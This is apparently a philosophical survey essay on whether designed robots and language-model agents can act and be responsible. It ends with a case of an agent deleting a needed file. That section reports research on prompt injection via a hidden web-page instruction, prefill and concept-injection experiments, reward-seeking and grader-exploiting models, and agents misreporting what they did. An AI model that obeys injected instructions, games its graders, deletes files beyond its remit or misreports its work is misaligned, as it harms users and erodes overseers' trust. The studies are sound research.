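In his thesis, Gudmunsen examines what he calls the Design Hypothesis, the claim that designing an agent always deprives it of the autonomy that responsibility requires. On his account, designing something means intentionally creating or modifying physical material so that the result has a function, and that function must explain a reasonable amount of what the thing does. A scientist who changes one gene in an embryo to protect the resulting person from cancer hasn't designed that person, because resistance to cancer explains very little of how anyone behaves.

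Gudmunsen takes the soft line about Ernie and Plum, and thinks design usually undermines autonomy. But he rejects the Design Hypothesis because he thinks design undermines autonomy only when the designer's actions are the causal source of what the agent does. If natural forces are the source, the agent can be autonomous even though someone deliberately started the process. He suggests that random design or artificial evolution might achieve this, and considers evolution more practical.

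By this standard, the maker who chose the number 5 is the source of the robot's push, so the robot isn't responsible. Suppose she instead lets simulated robots compete and reproduce for thousands of generations, and accepts whatever comes out. If the surviving robot also subtracts 5 for a crushed hand, it might be responsible for the same push. But if she repeats the process until she gets a robot she likes, she looks like the source again. An engineer who wanted to make a responsible robot would therefore have to give up control over what it valued. She might deserve more blame for releasing such a robot into an office, even though the robot could now also deserve some.

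Elsewhere he defends a more optimistic position, that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though the theories place different constraints on the designer and some are harder to satisfy than others. This is compatible with the thesis, which also allows that some designed agents could be responsible but draws a narrower conclusion because it relies on one kind of theory. If Frankfurt is right that history doesn't matter, the designer only needs to build a robot with the right capacities. Otherwise, she also has to make sure that the robot acquires its values in an acceptable way. So the sceptical conclusion about most designed robots depends on rejecting the hard line, which many people do because of cases like Beth's.

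### After the maker stops intervening

Buckareff objects to the first step of Pereboom's argument. He agrees that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, but says this is because Plum doesn't decide to kill White. According to Buckareff, an exercise of intentional agency has to begin with an intention that the agent forms in response to reasons, and the agent has to guide what follows until the intention is carried out. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, so he meets the first requirement. But the neuroscientists make sure he will make it up the way they want, so they are guiding the process instead of Plum. Buckareff compares them to Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who produced a patient's movements for him.

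In Case 4 nobody else can take over, so Plum guides his own decision. The difference doesn't depend on determinism. Buckareff would say that the neuroscientists had interfered with Plum's agency even if the button only made the murder more likely, and that ordinary causes would leave his agency intact even if they guaranteed the murder.

If an engineer lowers the door robot's concern for hands by radio while it deliberates, Buckareff's argument implies that the robot doesn't decide to push. In the more important case, she set this level of concern when she built the robot and never intervened again. The robot then seems to meet both requirements, because it forms its own intention and guides its own deliberation, using a value that is now part of it. The argument then gives no reason to deny that the robot acted intentionally.

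Buckareff's argument about the button doesn't show that the robot is responsible. He deliberately leaves Cases 2 and 3 and Mele's zygote open, and says that if the agent's agency is compromised in such cases, what is compromised is free agency. He is sympathetic to the hard line and to some versions of the soft line. He also concedes that Pereboom could start his argument from Case 2, though he thinks much of its force comes from Case 1. A critic can therefore accept everything Buckareff says about the button and still argue that a designed robot has the same excuse as Ernie.

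A designer may still be interfering with a robot after going home. Buckareff says that a device can take over from an agent just as a person can, if it carries out its designer's intentions by proxy. But an artificial part that simply does the work of a damaged part of the brain leaves the agent in control. Since the maker installed everything in the robot, we need a way to tell these two kinds of device apart.

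One way is to see whether the robot could still respond to a better reason. Imagine that its maker adds a chip that makes it push whenever it is about to decide to wait. If the door were going to crush the man's whole hand, the robot might subtract 10 rather than 5. Pushing at once would then be worth 10 − 10 = 0, less than the 4 for waiting. The robot would wait without the chip but push with it. The chip overrides the robot's deliberation, whereas the low value it gives to fingers is part of that deliberation.

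This test creates a problem for Buckareff's own treatment of Case 1. In Pereboom's version, the neuroscientists press the button just before Plum deliberates, and Plum remains responsive to reasons afterwards. That seems more like lowering the robot's number than installing the chip. If pressing the button counts as guiding Plum's decision, it isn't clear why choosing a robot's values at the factory doesn't count as guiding its decisions. If pressing the button doesn't count, Plum decides to kill White, and Buckareff needs another reason to excuse him.

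Plum still differs from the robot, because the button made him more selfish than he had been a moment before. He can therefore complain, as Beth can, that someone interfered with the person he was. A robot that has always cared very little about fingers can complain only that its maker should have made it better, a complaint many people could make about their parents.

### Reasons and algorithms

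Hooker (2018) argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a machine can be a free agent even if its owner can predict everything it does. Its agency depends on whether its behaviour has two explanations, one based on the algorithm (or, for a person, the biology) and the other on the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation, because it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito thought about whether to bite.

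Hooker imagines a robot that does the housework and one day leaves the dishes. When its owner asks why, it explains that its joints are starting to rust and its mechanic told it to stay away from water until it gets a rustproof coating. If the owner can usually talk to it like this, he can reasonably treat it as an agent, even if he knows its program well enough to predict what it will do. Hooker also thinks engineers can choose a machine's reasons in advance without making it less autonomous, since nature and society do the same to us.

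The door robot's low concern for fingers would therefore not prevent it from being a free agent in Hooker's sense. But Hooker also holds that reasons explain behaviour only if they are coherent, and that unethical reasons never are, because someone who acts on them can't consistently want everyone with the same reasons to act the same way. It follows that unethical behaviour is not action. If the robot was wrong to push, it didn't act, and neither does a burglar when he breaks into a house. This is hard to believe, since the robot's reasons explain why it pushed instead of waiting.

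Hooker thinks we should stop asking who is responsible, so he doesn't need to decide whether to blame the robot. He points out that we don't usually prosecute parents when their grown-up children commit crimes, and that many criminals had terrible childhoods. He thinks all behaviour has physical and social causes, so we should look for measures that will improve it. We could repair the robot and make its manufacturer pay for the injury, even if the company took every precaution, as American product liability law already does in some cases.

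These measures would probably protect other people's fingers. They would also treat the robot as something to manage, which is the objective attitude Wolf recommended towards her android. Hooker would extend much the same treatment to people, while respecting their autonomy. The injured man might accept all this and still want the robot to apologise. He could reasonably expect a sincere apology only if the robot could understand why it should have waited.

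## How far judgements about the cases can be trusted

Two groups of people hear different versions of a story in which a robot pushes a door. In one version the door bruises a man's hand, and in the other it takes off his finger. The robot's push, goals, beliefs and history are the same in both. Some philosophers think a worse result can make an agent more blameworthy, but it can hardly turn a mere movement into an action. If the groups disagree about whether the robot acted, the way the story was told has probably affected their answers.

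Most robot cases depend on the reader agreeing with a verdict. Wolf expects us to see that resenting her android would be irrational, and Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum when the neuroscientists press their button. Philosophers often present such verdicts as what "we" think, a claim that can be checked. Sparrow wrote that "we typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. But *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer 2021) cites experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for violating moral norms.

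### Telling people that the robot is conscious

In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2020) asked students at Georgia State University about robots that look, talk and act just like people. In the first experiment, 324 students read about robots that learn from experience, robots preprogrammed with everything they need to know, or human beings. The behaviour was the same in every version. For example, someone gets a hand slammed in a car door, yells and guards it carefully. The students then rated statements about free will, blame and feelings from 1 to 7.

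The students attributed much less free will and responsibility to the robots than to the humans. But it made no detectable difference whether the robots had learned or come preprogrammed, a distinction that mattered a great deal to Putnam and Dretske. Perhaps the students thought it was irrelevant. Nahmias and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people already picture robots as preprogrammed and a few sentences can't change that.

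In the second experiment, some of the 278 students read that the robots actually feel pain and experience emotions, and others read that they only appear to. Students rated the conscious robots only about 0.3 of a point higher on free will, and not significantly higher on responsibility. An earlier study by Joshua Shepherd found a broader effect. In his story, a humanoid called Sal finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. People tended to call Sal free and morally responsible if they had read that he was conscious, and tended not to if they had read that he wasn't.

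Nahmias and colleagues think consciousness matters because nothing can matter to an agent that has no feelings. Their figures give this some support. When they controlled for how much each student thought the robots could feel emotions, the effect of the description on free will fell from 0.31 to 0.003. Whether students thought the robots could experience sounds and smells made no significant difference. But the experimenters varied consciousness, not emotion, so a student who already thought the robots were free might have credited them with guilt and pride for that reason. It would help to test descriptions of robots that have sensations but no emotions.

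These results raise a doubt about judgements of Wolf's android. A reader who wouldn't resent the android may be imagining something that feels nothing, in which case the programmer's role has little influence on her verdict.

### The same act by a person, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer had 513 people in the United States each read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does.

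People judged the act about equally wrong whoever did it. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution explained about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, while the kind of agent explained only about 4%. People were generally as willing to say that the robot knew as they were to say that the employee knew, but the story had just told them that Jarvis knew. They could also rate weaker descriptions, such as that Jarvis merely "had information", and their ratings of these are more informative: they didn't favour them more for the robot than for the employee.

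In the result closest to the two stories about the door, people blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when it harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer suggest that we look for a human to hold responsible when there are real victims. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak, because even where it was clearest, chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in twenty. Stuart and Kneer also cite a study in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew with the harm. So it is hard to predict whether a lost finger would raise or lower the robot's share of the blame.

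Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) varied the robot's abilities in a related experiment with 347 people. Each version of Jarvis was aware of a 20% risk of pollution. A simple robot had concepts of potatoes, dollars and yields, but not of pollution or human health. A conversational robot also had those concepts, could use language, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. An emotional robot had all these abilities and something like feelings. It had learned "distress" by associating it with states such as a low battery.

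People blamed the simple robot much less than the other two, but thought its act was about as wrong as theirs. They may have been distinguishing wrongdoing from responsibility, as Semler does, or they may only have meant that using the fertiliser was a bad idea. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine once it understands minds. But the conversational robot had also gained language and the concept of human health, and the experiment can't show which of these changes led people to blame it more.

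Readers blamed the emotional robot no more than the conversational one. This seems to count against the idea that feelings matter to blame, but readers may not have thought that a robot with a low battery felt anything.

Judgements can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked about eight kinds of responsibility for bail decisions, in two experiments with 200 people each. People blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally, but gave the humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern the present and future. A survey with only a question about whether the machine was "responsible" could have missed this difference.

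### An AI agent that hacks a bank

Stuart and Kneer worry that their participants may have imagined futuristic, humanlike machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses a scenario closer to present systems, in which an AI makes money by hacking bank accounts. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read one of three versions and rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100.

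| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI hacks the accounts in every version, but people blamed it much more when hacking was its own idea. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. These participants evidently didn't share the view that a machine escapes blame because somebody else gave it its ultimate purpose.

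Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it, blame for the person averaged about 87, compared with 47 for the AI that had obeyed the same instruction. They suggest that people see an AI as less able to disobey orders. The stories didn't say this, so readers would have had to assume it.

In another version, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. The figures come from separately recruited groups, so differences between the participants may explain some of the drop. But it seems a writer can make a user look less guilty just by describing the machine as two things instead of one.

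### Jane and Jane-R

In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose asked 81 people about Jane, a two-week-old baby, and Jane-R, a robot made of steel and silicon. Jane-R cries if someone pinches her and needs her nappy changed, and even someone who looked after both of them for a day couldn't tell which was which. In the story, a bee stings them both. People rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that each of them feels pain. McLaughlin and Rose also asked about itches, warmth and pressure, and about robot copies of a koala, a praying mantis and a Venus flytrap.

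People attributed far more sensation to the living things than to the robots. More of them thought that a Venus flytrap had feelings than thought so of the robot baby. In a second experiment with 170 people, those who did well on a short test of reflective thinking tended to be even less willing to say that the robots felt anything. (*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) mentions a similar finding, that people place robots further from the centre of their moral concern than apple trees and murderers.)

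McLaughlin and Rose conclude that people think a thing's material and structure can affect whether it has feelings, even when they don't affect its behaviour. Ziff, who once taught McLaughlin, said something similar about robots and living things.

The pairs don't isolate material, because a company also designed Jane-R and nobody designed Jane. McLaughlin and Rose describe a being that could separate the two factors, a baby called Art who grows from a sperm and an egg that scientists have built out of basic molecules. If people thought that Art felt the sting, being artificial would not be what counted against Jane-R. Participants also always rated the robot just before the living thing, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. About a quarter of them didn't think the scenario was possible, so they may not have been judging the robot in the story.

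McLaughlin and Rose themselves see no reason to think that a flytrap feels anything, so they don't treat the popular judgement as proof. They say only that anyone who thinks identical behaviour guarantees identical feelings has to show that people are wrong. That is reasonable, but if people are wrong about the flytrap, we also need a reason to trust them about the robot.

### How a story can steer its reader

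A critic might say that the descriptions in robot cases lead readers to a particular verdict, for example by giving the robot a human shape. McLaughlin and Rose note that eyes, faces and lifelike movement trigger quick reactions, and that soldiers have risked their lives to save bomb-detecting robots they had grown attached to. Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. People blamed a humanoid robot that refused to do this about as much as a human who refused, but they put more blame on machines that looked more mechanical.

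Vivid details can have a similar effect. Two crushed fingers make us want to find a culprit, and saying that the robot "decided" to push suggests that the robot is the culprit.

A story can also leave the reader to guess whether the robot is conscious, and the usual guess may change over time. According to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), one study found that most Americans accepted some possibility that language models have conscious experience, although people still attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things. A reader today may therefore imagine the android in Wolf's 1981 paper differently from how its first readers did.

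Comparing cases that differ in only one feature can expose these influences. Suppose four groups each read a different version of Wolf's android case, in which the android either has a programmer or doesn't, and either has feelings or doesn't. If people's resentment averages, in invented numbers, 2 out of 10 for both unfeeling androids, 6 for the feeling android with a programmer, and 7 for the feeling android without one, then most of the reluctance to resent Wolf's android comes from the belief that it feels nothing. A philosopher can't run this test on herself, because she has read all four versions and knows which answer would support her view.

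But an experimenter controls only the text of a story, not what readers assume. If people assume that an AI can't refuse an order, a story about an obedient AI and one about an obedient person differ in more than the kind of agent. Experimenters can address this by asking participants what they assumed, then writing another pair of stories that state whether each agent could refuse. Even that may fail if participants don't take in the new information, as happened with the students who read about learning robots.

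### What a survey can correct

A survey can refute a claim about what everyone thinks. If a philosopher argues that machines can't be blameworthy because nobody would blame one, Malle's percentages are good evidence against that claim. A survey can also show that a verdict depends on something the argument treats as irrelevant, which is a reason to rewrite the case. Nahmias and colleagues add that anyone who thinks free will doesn't require consciousness should explain why most people disagree. They point out that every responsible agent we have met so far has seemed to be conscious, which may be the explanation.

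A survey cannot establish that a robot really is to blame. Stuart and Kneer say this about their own results, though they think that if enough people blame machines, the practice will acquire moral and legal significance even if it is a mistake. A survey also cannot replace the reasoning that follows a verdict. If most people blamed Plum in Case 1, Pereboom would lose a premise he needs to persuade them, but his claim that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next would still need an answer.

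These experiments also provide more evidence about responsibility than about action. Participants answered questions about blame, wrongness, knowledge, freedom and feeling, but none were asked directly whether the machine had done anything or had only moved.

People can also agree confidently and be wrong. McLaughlin and Rose recall a 1457 trial of a sow and her piglets for murdering a child. The court convicted the sow but acquitted the piglets as too immature to make informed choices, wrongly applying to pigs a distinction that makes sense for people.

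## Applying the tests to AI agents built on language models

Anna asks the program that maintains the office computers to free some disk space. At 11:58, the program deletes hands.dat, a large file of pictures that the door robot uses to recognise fingers. At noon, the robot pushes the door shut and crushes two of someone's fingers. The only trace of the deletion is one line in the program's log, with the command and the time.

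The program is a language-model agent, which combines a language model with other software. On its own, the model turns one piece of text into another and, as Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains, keeps no memory between queries. The software queries the model repeatedly, stores notes in text files, describes the surroundings to it in words, and carries out the commands it writes.

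At least five different causes could have put the same line in the log:

1. A developer wrote the command into the model's output, as if the model had produced it.
2. While looking for advice about disk space, the agent read a web page in which a stranger had hidden an instruction to delete the file.
3. In training, the model so often answered requests for space by deleting the largest file that such a request now sets off the command, whatever the file is for.
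4. The agent compared the files, worked out that deleting this one would free enough space, and decided to delete it.
5. A researcher altered the model's internal activity while it was running, and this made it write the command.

### Words that somebody else wrote

A developer who writes the whole command is in the same position as Ben with his joystick. Nothing in the model affected whether the file was deleted, so the deletion was the developer's act and not the agent's. The company that runs the model, at least, can easily get evidence of this by recording which words the model produced and which ones somebody supplied.

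A developer often supplies only the beginning of an answer, and what comes next may depend on the model. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between options such as independent and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it favoured the other choice, broke off mid-sentence and let the model continue. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, moved away from the choice they had written for it about 49% of the time. So if the developer wrote only "The largest file is hands.dat, so I should", and the model could have gone on to keep the file, the deletion was partly the model's doing.

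An agent can give a wrong answer when asked whether it meant to delete the file. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, that shows how this can happen. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but put a random word, such as "bread", in the model's answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Models usually replied that it was an accident.

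In other trials, Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity while it read the sentence. Lindsey found the pattern for this concept by recording the model's activity when it was about to talk about bread and subtracting its average activity for other words. With this pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept "bread" as intended and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

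The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Inserting an unrelated concept didn't reduce the disavowals as much, and inserting the right concept after the word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. This suggests that the model was checking the word against its own earlier activity. But the effect appeared only when the concept was inserted slightly past the middle of the model's layers, and it was weaker in most of the other Claude models. Lindsey asked the question in only one way, and warns that models never encounter such insertions in ordinary use.

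A model that accepts "bread" as its own is mistaken, because the experimenter put the word there and the inserted concept did not help produce it. The model has something like an intention that matches the word but didn't cause it, like whichever of Anna's two desires she didn't act on.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose internals anyone can examine. They asked it to think of a food and explain why the food was interesting, but began its answer for it with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had written that opening. Across five topics, it put the probability that someone else had at between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the model's stored processing of the original request with its processing of a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to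 0.16 for the fifth.

The replacement changed the model's verdict even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, so the altered state couldn't have caused the answer. It is as if someone rewrote Anna's diary over lunch and she then sincerely reported that she had planned her morning that way.

An agent's testimony can mislead in simpler ways too. Wang and colleagues showed models records of programming work and asked whether they had produced it. Some, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim the work if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. In the questions about preferences, Opus 4.5 never denied writing its own words, but it recognised only 9 to 35% of the insertions that went against its preferences. When the researchers just asked models to continue a conversation, the models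 almost never pointed out that somebody had replaced one of their messages. An agent's failure to object to the command in its log is therefore very weak evidence that the agent wrote the command.

### An instruction in a web page

The stranger who hid the instruction in the page wasn't controlling the agent directly, and could only hope that some agent would read it. Suppose Anna finds a note, forged in her manager's name, asking her to shut the door at noon. If she shuts it, she does so intentionally, but she carries out the forger's plan unintentionally. Likewise, the agent may have deleted the file intentionally under the description "freeing space for Anna" but not under "obeying a stranger".

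The agent may instead have responded to the instruction as the reflex robot responds to the edge of a door. An investigator can test this by repeating the job with slightly different pages. One page might make it obvious that the instruction comes from a stranger, and another might mention that the door robot needs the file. If the agent deletes the file every time, it may be obeying anything that looks like a command, and there is little reason to call the deletion intentional. If it deletes the file only when the instruction seems to serve Anna's request, it seems more likely to have been deceived, which requires beliefs or states that function like them.

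The comparison with Anna isn't perfect, because she can hardly mistake a note for her own decision. A language model receives the user's request, the web page and its own earlier output as one sequence of text, and has to work out which words came from where. How confidently it predicts the next word gives it some evidence. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models read their own and one another's answers, each model predicted the next word most confidently in its own. But the researchers used fairly simple prompts, and say they don't know what happens when a model's own words alternate with documents and the output of other programs, as they do throughout an agent's work.

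Even if the agent acted, the stranger is the obvious person to blame. Whoever let the agent delete files based on the contents of a web page may also deserve some blame.

### A memorised routine

If the deletion was a memorised routine, it resembles the robot's recorded run across the office. The investigator can tell the agent that the disk already has plenty of space. If the agent deletes the file anyway, it wasn't trying to free space. She can also tell the agent what the file is for, to see whether it treats anything as a reason to stop.

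The routine is more plausibly an action than the recording is, because nobody wrote it. Perhaps training strengthened it because deleting large files usually did free space, which is the kind of history that Dretske thought could give a machine a reason. People also often act out of habit. Anna locks the office every evening without thinking about it, but she would stop turning the key if someone called out from inside. The agent's habit is like hers if a warning would make it stop; otherwise, the deletion is closer to mere movement.

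The same form of cheating can come from habit or from reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may exploit a flaw in how its work is graded because it has learned one narrow trick, without considering the grader. Another model may work out what the grader rewards and do it. When the task changes, the first model's trick should fail, while the second model should look for something else that the grader would reward.

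### A plan for the task

Suppose the model wrote, before the command, that Anna needs 40 gigabytes, that hands.dat takes up 45, and that nobody has opened the file for a month, so it can be deleted. Of the five causes, this reasoning gives the best case for intentional action. But the model may have settled on the deletion before writing it, in which case the reasoning would only be a justification.

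Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this in a small language model that had to find its way round a grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once. The average probability that the model gave to its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. This nearly always happened before the model stated its choice, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier.

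The reasoning still has some use, since the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Okcu and colleagues also gave the model reasoning it had written for a different decision, and its choice followed that reasoning. So the text influences what the model does, though much of the second half may come too late to matter. An investigator could use both methods on the deletion. If the model would have chosen to delete hands.dat before looking at any of the files, comparing them didn't lead it to that choice.

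A model can also have the right information and not use it. In three examples that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it. They distinguish this kind of failure from simple ignorance by estimating how much the model expects to lose through its choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's internal state gives a probability of 0.8 that nobody needs the file. Deleting it is worth 10 if nobody needs it and −50 if somebody does, and keeping it is worth 0. The average value of deleting it is then

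0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2.

If the agent deletes the file, it does 2 points worse, by its own estimate, than if it had made the best choice available without asking. This difference is the belief-action gap. The agent could also have asked whether anybody needed the file and deleted it only if nobody did. That would score 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average, which is 8 more than its best choice without asking. A large belief-action gap looks like acting against one's better judgement, and failing to ask when the answer would add so many points looks like carelessness.

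In the grid, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. These figures are rough because they depend on guessing from the model's moves how much it values each position. Even when the model had reasoned, those guesses predicted only 45% of its moves in new positions, compared with 25% for picking one of the four moves at random.

Some of an agent's plans last longer than one stretch of reasoning. It might write "delete hands.dat at noon" in its notes at nine o'clock and read the note three hours later. Anna also relies on her diary, but she usually remembers something of why she wrote each entry. The language model remembers nothing between queries, so if someone changed the file name in the note, the agent might delete a different file and take that to be its original plan. The investigator therefore needs the history of the notes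 as well as the final command.

None of this shows that the agent is responsible. To be responsible, it would at least have to be able to treat the danger to people's hands as a reason to keep the file. Blame starts to make more sense if someone explains what the robot will do without the file, and the agent understands the explanation but deletes the file anyway.

### Pleasing the grader

An agent that planned the deletion may have done it for Anna, or because it had learned that graders, the people or programs that score a model's answers, give high marks for freeing space. As long as graders reward what Anna wants, both motives lead to the same behaviour.

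Højmark and colleagues separated these motives by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks which implied that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code, while users or developers prefer another. They trained a second copy on the reverse. Then they counted how often each copy wrote loops the first way. The difference between the two rates, which they call the grader gap, shows whose preference the model follows.

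The same method could test an agent that deletes files. Copy A would learn that graders reward deleting files while users want to keep them, and copy B would learn the opposite. Some invented results show what the comparison would reveal:

| What drives the agent | Copy A deletes | Copy B deletes | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing graders | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Pleasing users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
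| A habit of deleting | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Using two copies matters because, if the researchers had trained only copy A, a high rate of deletion might have resulted simply from training on articles that mentioned deletion.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the choice was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed closer to zero. In tests where honesty conflicted with finishing a task, the model's belief about which one graders rewarded affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's.

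To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

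This is unusually direct evidence about a machine's motives, because the researchers changed a belief and the behaviour changed with it. But it doesn't show why the late version of o3 sided with graders. The model may have sought their approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Investigators have also had to ask about motives after real incidents. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that a group of OpenAI agents that had misbehaved during a test seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored.

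### A change inside the model

A researcher who alters the model's internal activity might force the word "delete" into its output, whatever else the model is computing. This is like the burst of current that sent the robot lurching into the door, so the agent doesn't act. The alteration might instead make the agent care less about other people's files, so that it compares them as usual but reaches a different decision. The agent is then like Professor Plum after the neuroscientists have pressed their button. It may have deleted the file intentionally, but it has a good excuse.

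To tell these apart, the investigator needs to know what the researcher changed and to rerun the agent with that change in place. If the agent spares the file when it learns that the robot needs it, the change hasn't bypassed the agent's reasoning.

Researchers have made changes that seem to work through a model's character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes patterns of activity that occur when a model reads about people who are flattering, secretive or sarcastic. Strengthening one of these patterns makes the model behave the same way. But when Okcu and colleagues edited their model's internal activity while it reasoned, the edits had only a limited effect on its moves, even though replacing its written reasoning redirected them.

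The agent might detect the interference. In another test, Lindsey inserted a concept and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injected thought when there was none. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large models that outsiders can examine. One of them, Qwen3, detected up to 54% of the insertions, depending on the layer, but named no more than 14% correctly. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found no false alarms in models open to outside examination, and traced the ability to training that comes after the initial training on text.

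However, a model might notice that something is odd without noticing that anybody has interfered with it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often reported an injected thought in these trials too, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The researchers couldn't try this on the Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activity. If the agent reports that something made it delete the file, this may be a reason to look for tampering, but a strange request from Anna could have prompted the same report.

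### What would be doing the acting

Some philosophers would object that none of the five causes could make the deletion an agent's action, because the program isn't an agent. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have argued that some language agents have beliefs and desires. Butlin replies in *The Agency in Language Agents* that it isn't obvious they are agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. As Sorbonne Université presents it, his test is again whether a system produces its outputs because they are useful. A model that has only learned to predict text may write a deletion command because people tend to write one after a request like Anna's, not because deleting files frees space.

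This objection is weaker against agents that have also been trained with rewards for completing whole tasks, as today's agents usually have. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* says that the initial training on text plants the seeds of agency, by teaching a model to talk like an agent, and that reinforcement learning makes them grow. The o3 results fit this description, since the model's behaviour depended more on what it believed would earn rewards as reinforcement learning continued.

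Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, deny that language-model agents have the coherent, lasting goals we expect of ordinary agents. This is a good reason not to attribute a ten-year ambition to the program, but freeing some disk space requires a goal that lasts only a few minutes. Chai and Railton require less for agency, and credit AI systems with "some degree of agency" because these systems can act on the world and on other agents.

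In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) call language models "interlocutor automata" rather than agents, but think that a person and a model together can produce a new form of agency, which they call "midtended". The deletion might be an example. Anna intended to free space but had no particular file in mind, and the model chose the file. If she had approved its choice without looking closely, it would be hard to say which of them had decided to delete hands.dat.

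It is also unclear what "the agent" refers to. According to Marks and colleagues, a language model first learns to predict what all sorts of people and fictional characters would write, and further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. This explains some odd results. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, perhaps because it learns to play the sort of character who would write such code. This doesn't happen when the training requests ask for insecure code, presumably because writing such code on request isn't a sign of malice.

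Wolf compared her android and its programmer to a character and an author. Unlike a character in a novel, the Assistant can delete someone's files, because software carries out its commands. Being a character therefore doesn't prevent it from acting. It matters more whether the model has purposes of its own in playing the part. On one view that Marks and colleagues describe, the model is like a monster behind a mask, using the Assistant for its own ends. The deletion would then be the monster's doing, much as the push was Ben's. On the opposite view, the model is more like a computer's operating system, and nothing behind the Assistant wants anything. Marks and colleagues leave the question open.

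Asvin G. and Lindsey think that further training shifts a model from simulating a character towards "enaction", in which the model treats the character's words as its own actions. When they asked for an interesting food 50 times, the trained model was much more likely than the original to keep choosing the same one. It also became less certain about what to write next if someone had started its answer with a different food. These results suggest that something in the trained model settles what it will say before it says it, but a model that was distinct from its character could also plan the character's words.

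In a later paper, Butlin and a co-author ask which of the things connected with a language model, if any, could be a mind. The candidates include a single running conversation, the character within one conversation, and the character as it appears wherever the model runs. Suppose the deletion is planned in one conversation and recorded in a note, and the note is then read and the file deleted in another conversation with the same model. If minds belong to single conversations, one agent formed the plan and another carried it out, but if the character is the same agent wherever the model runs, that agent did both.
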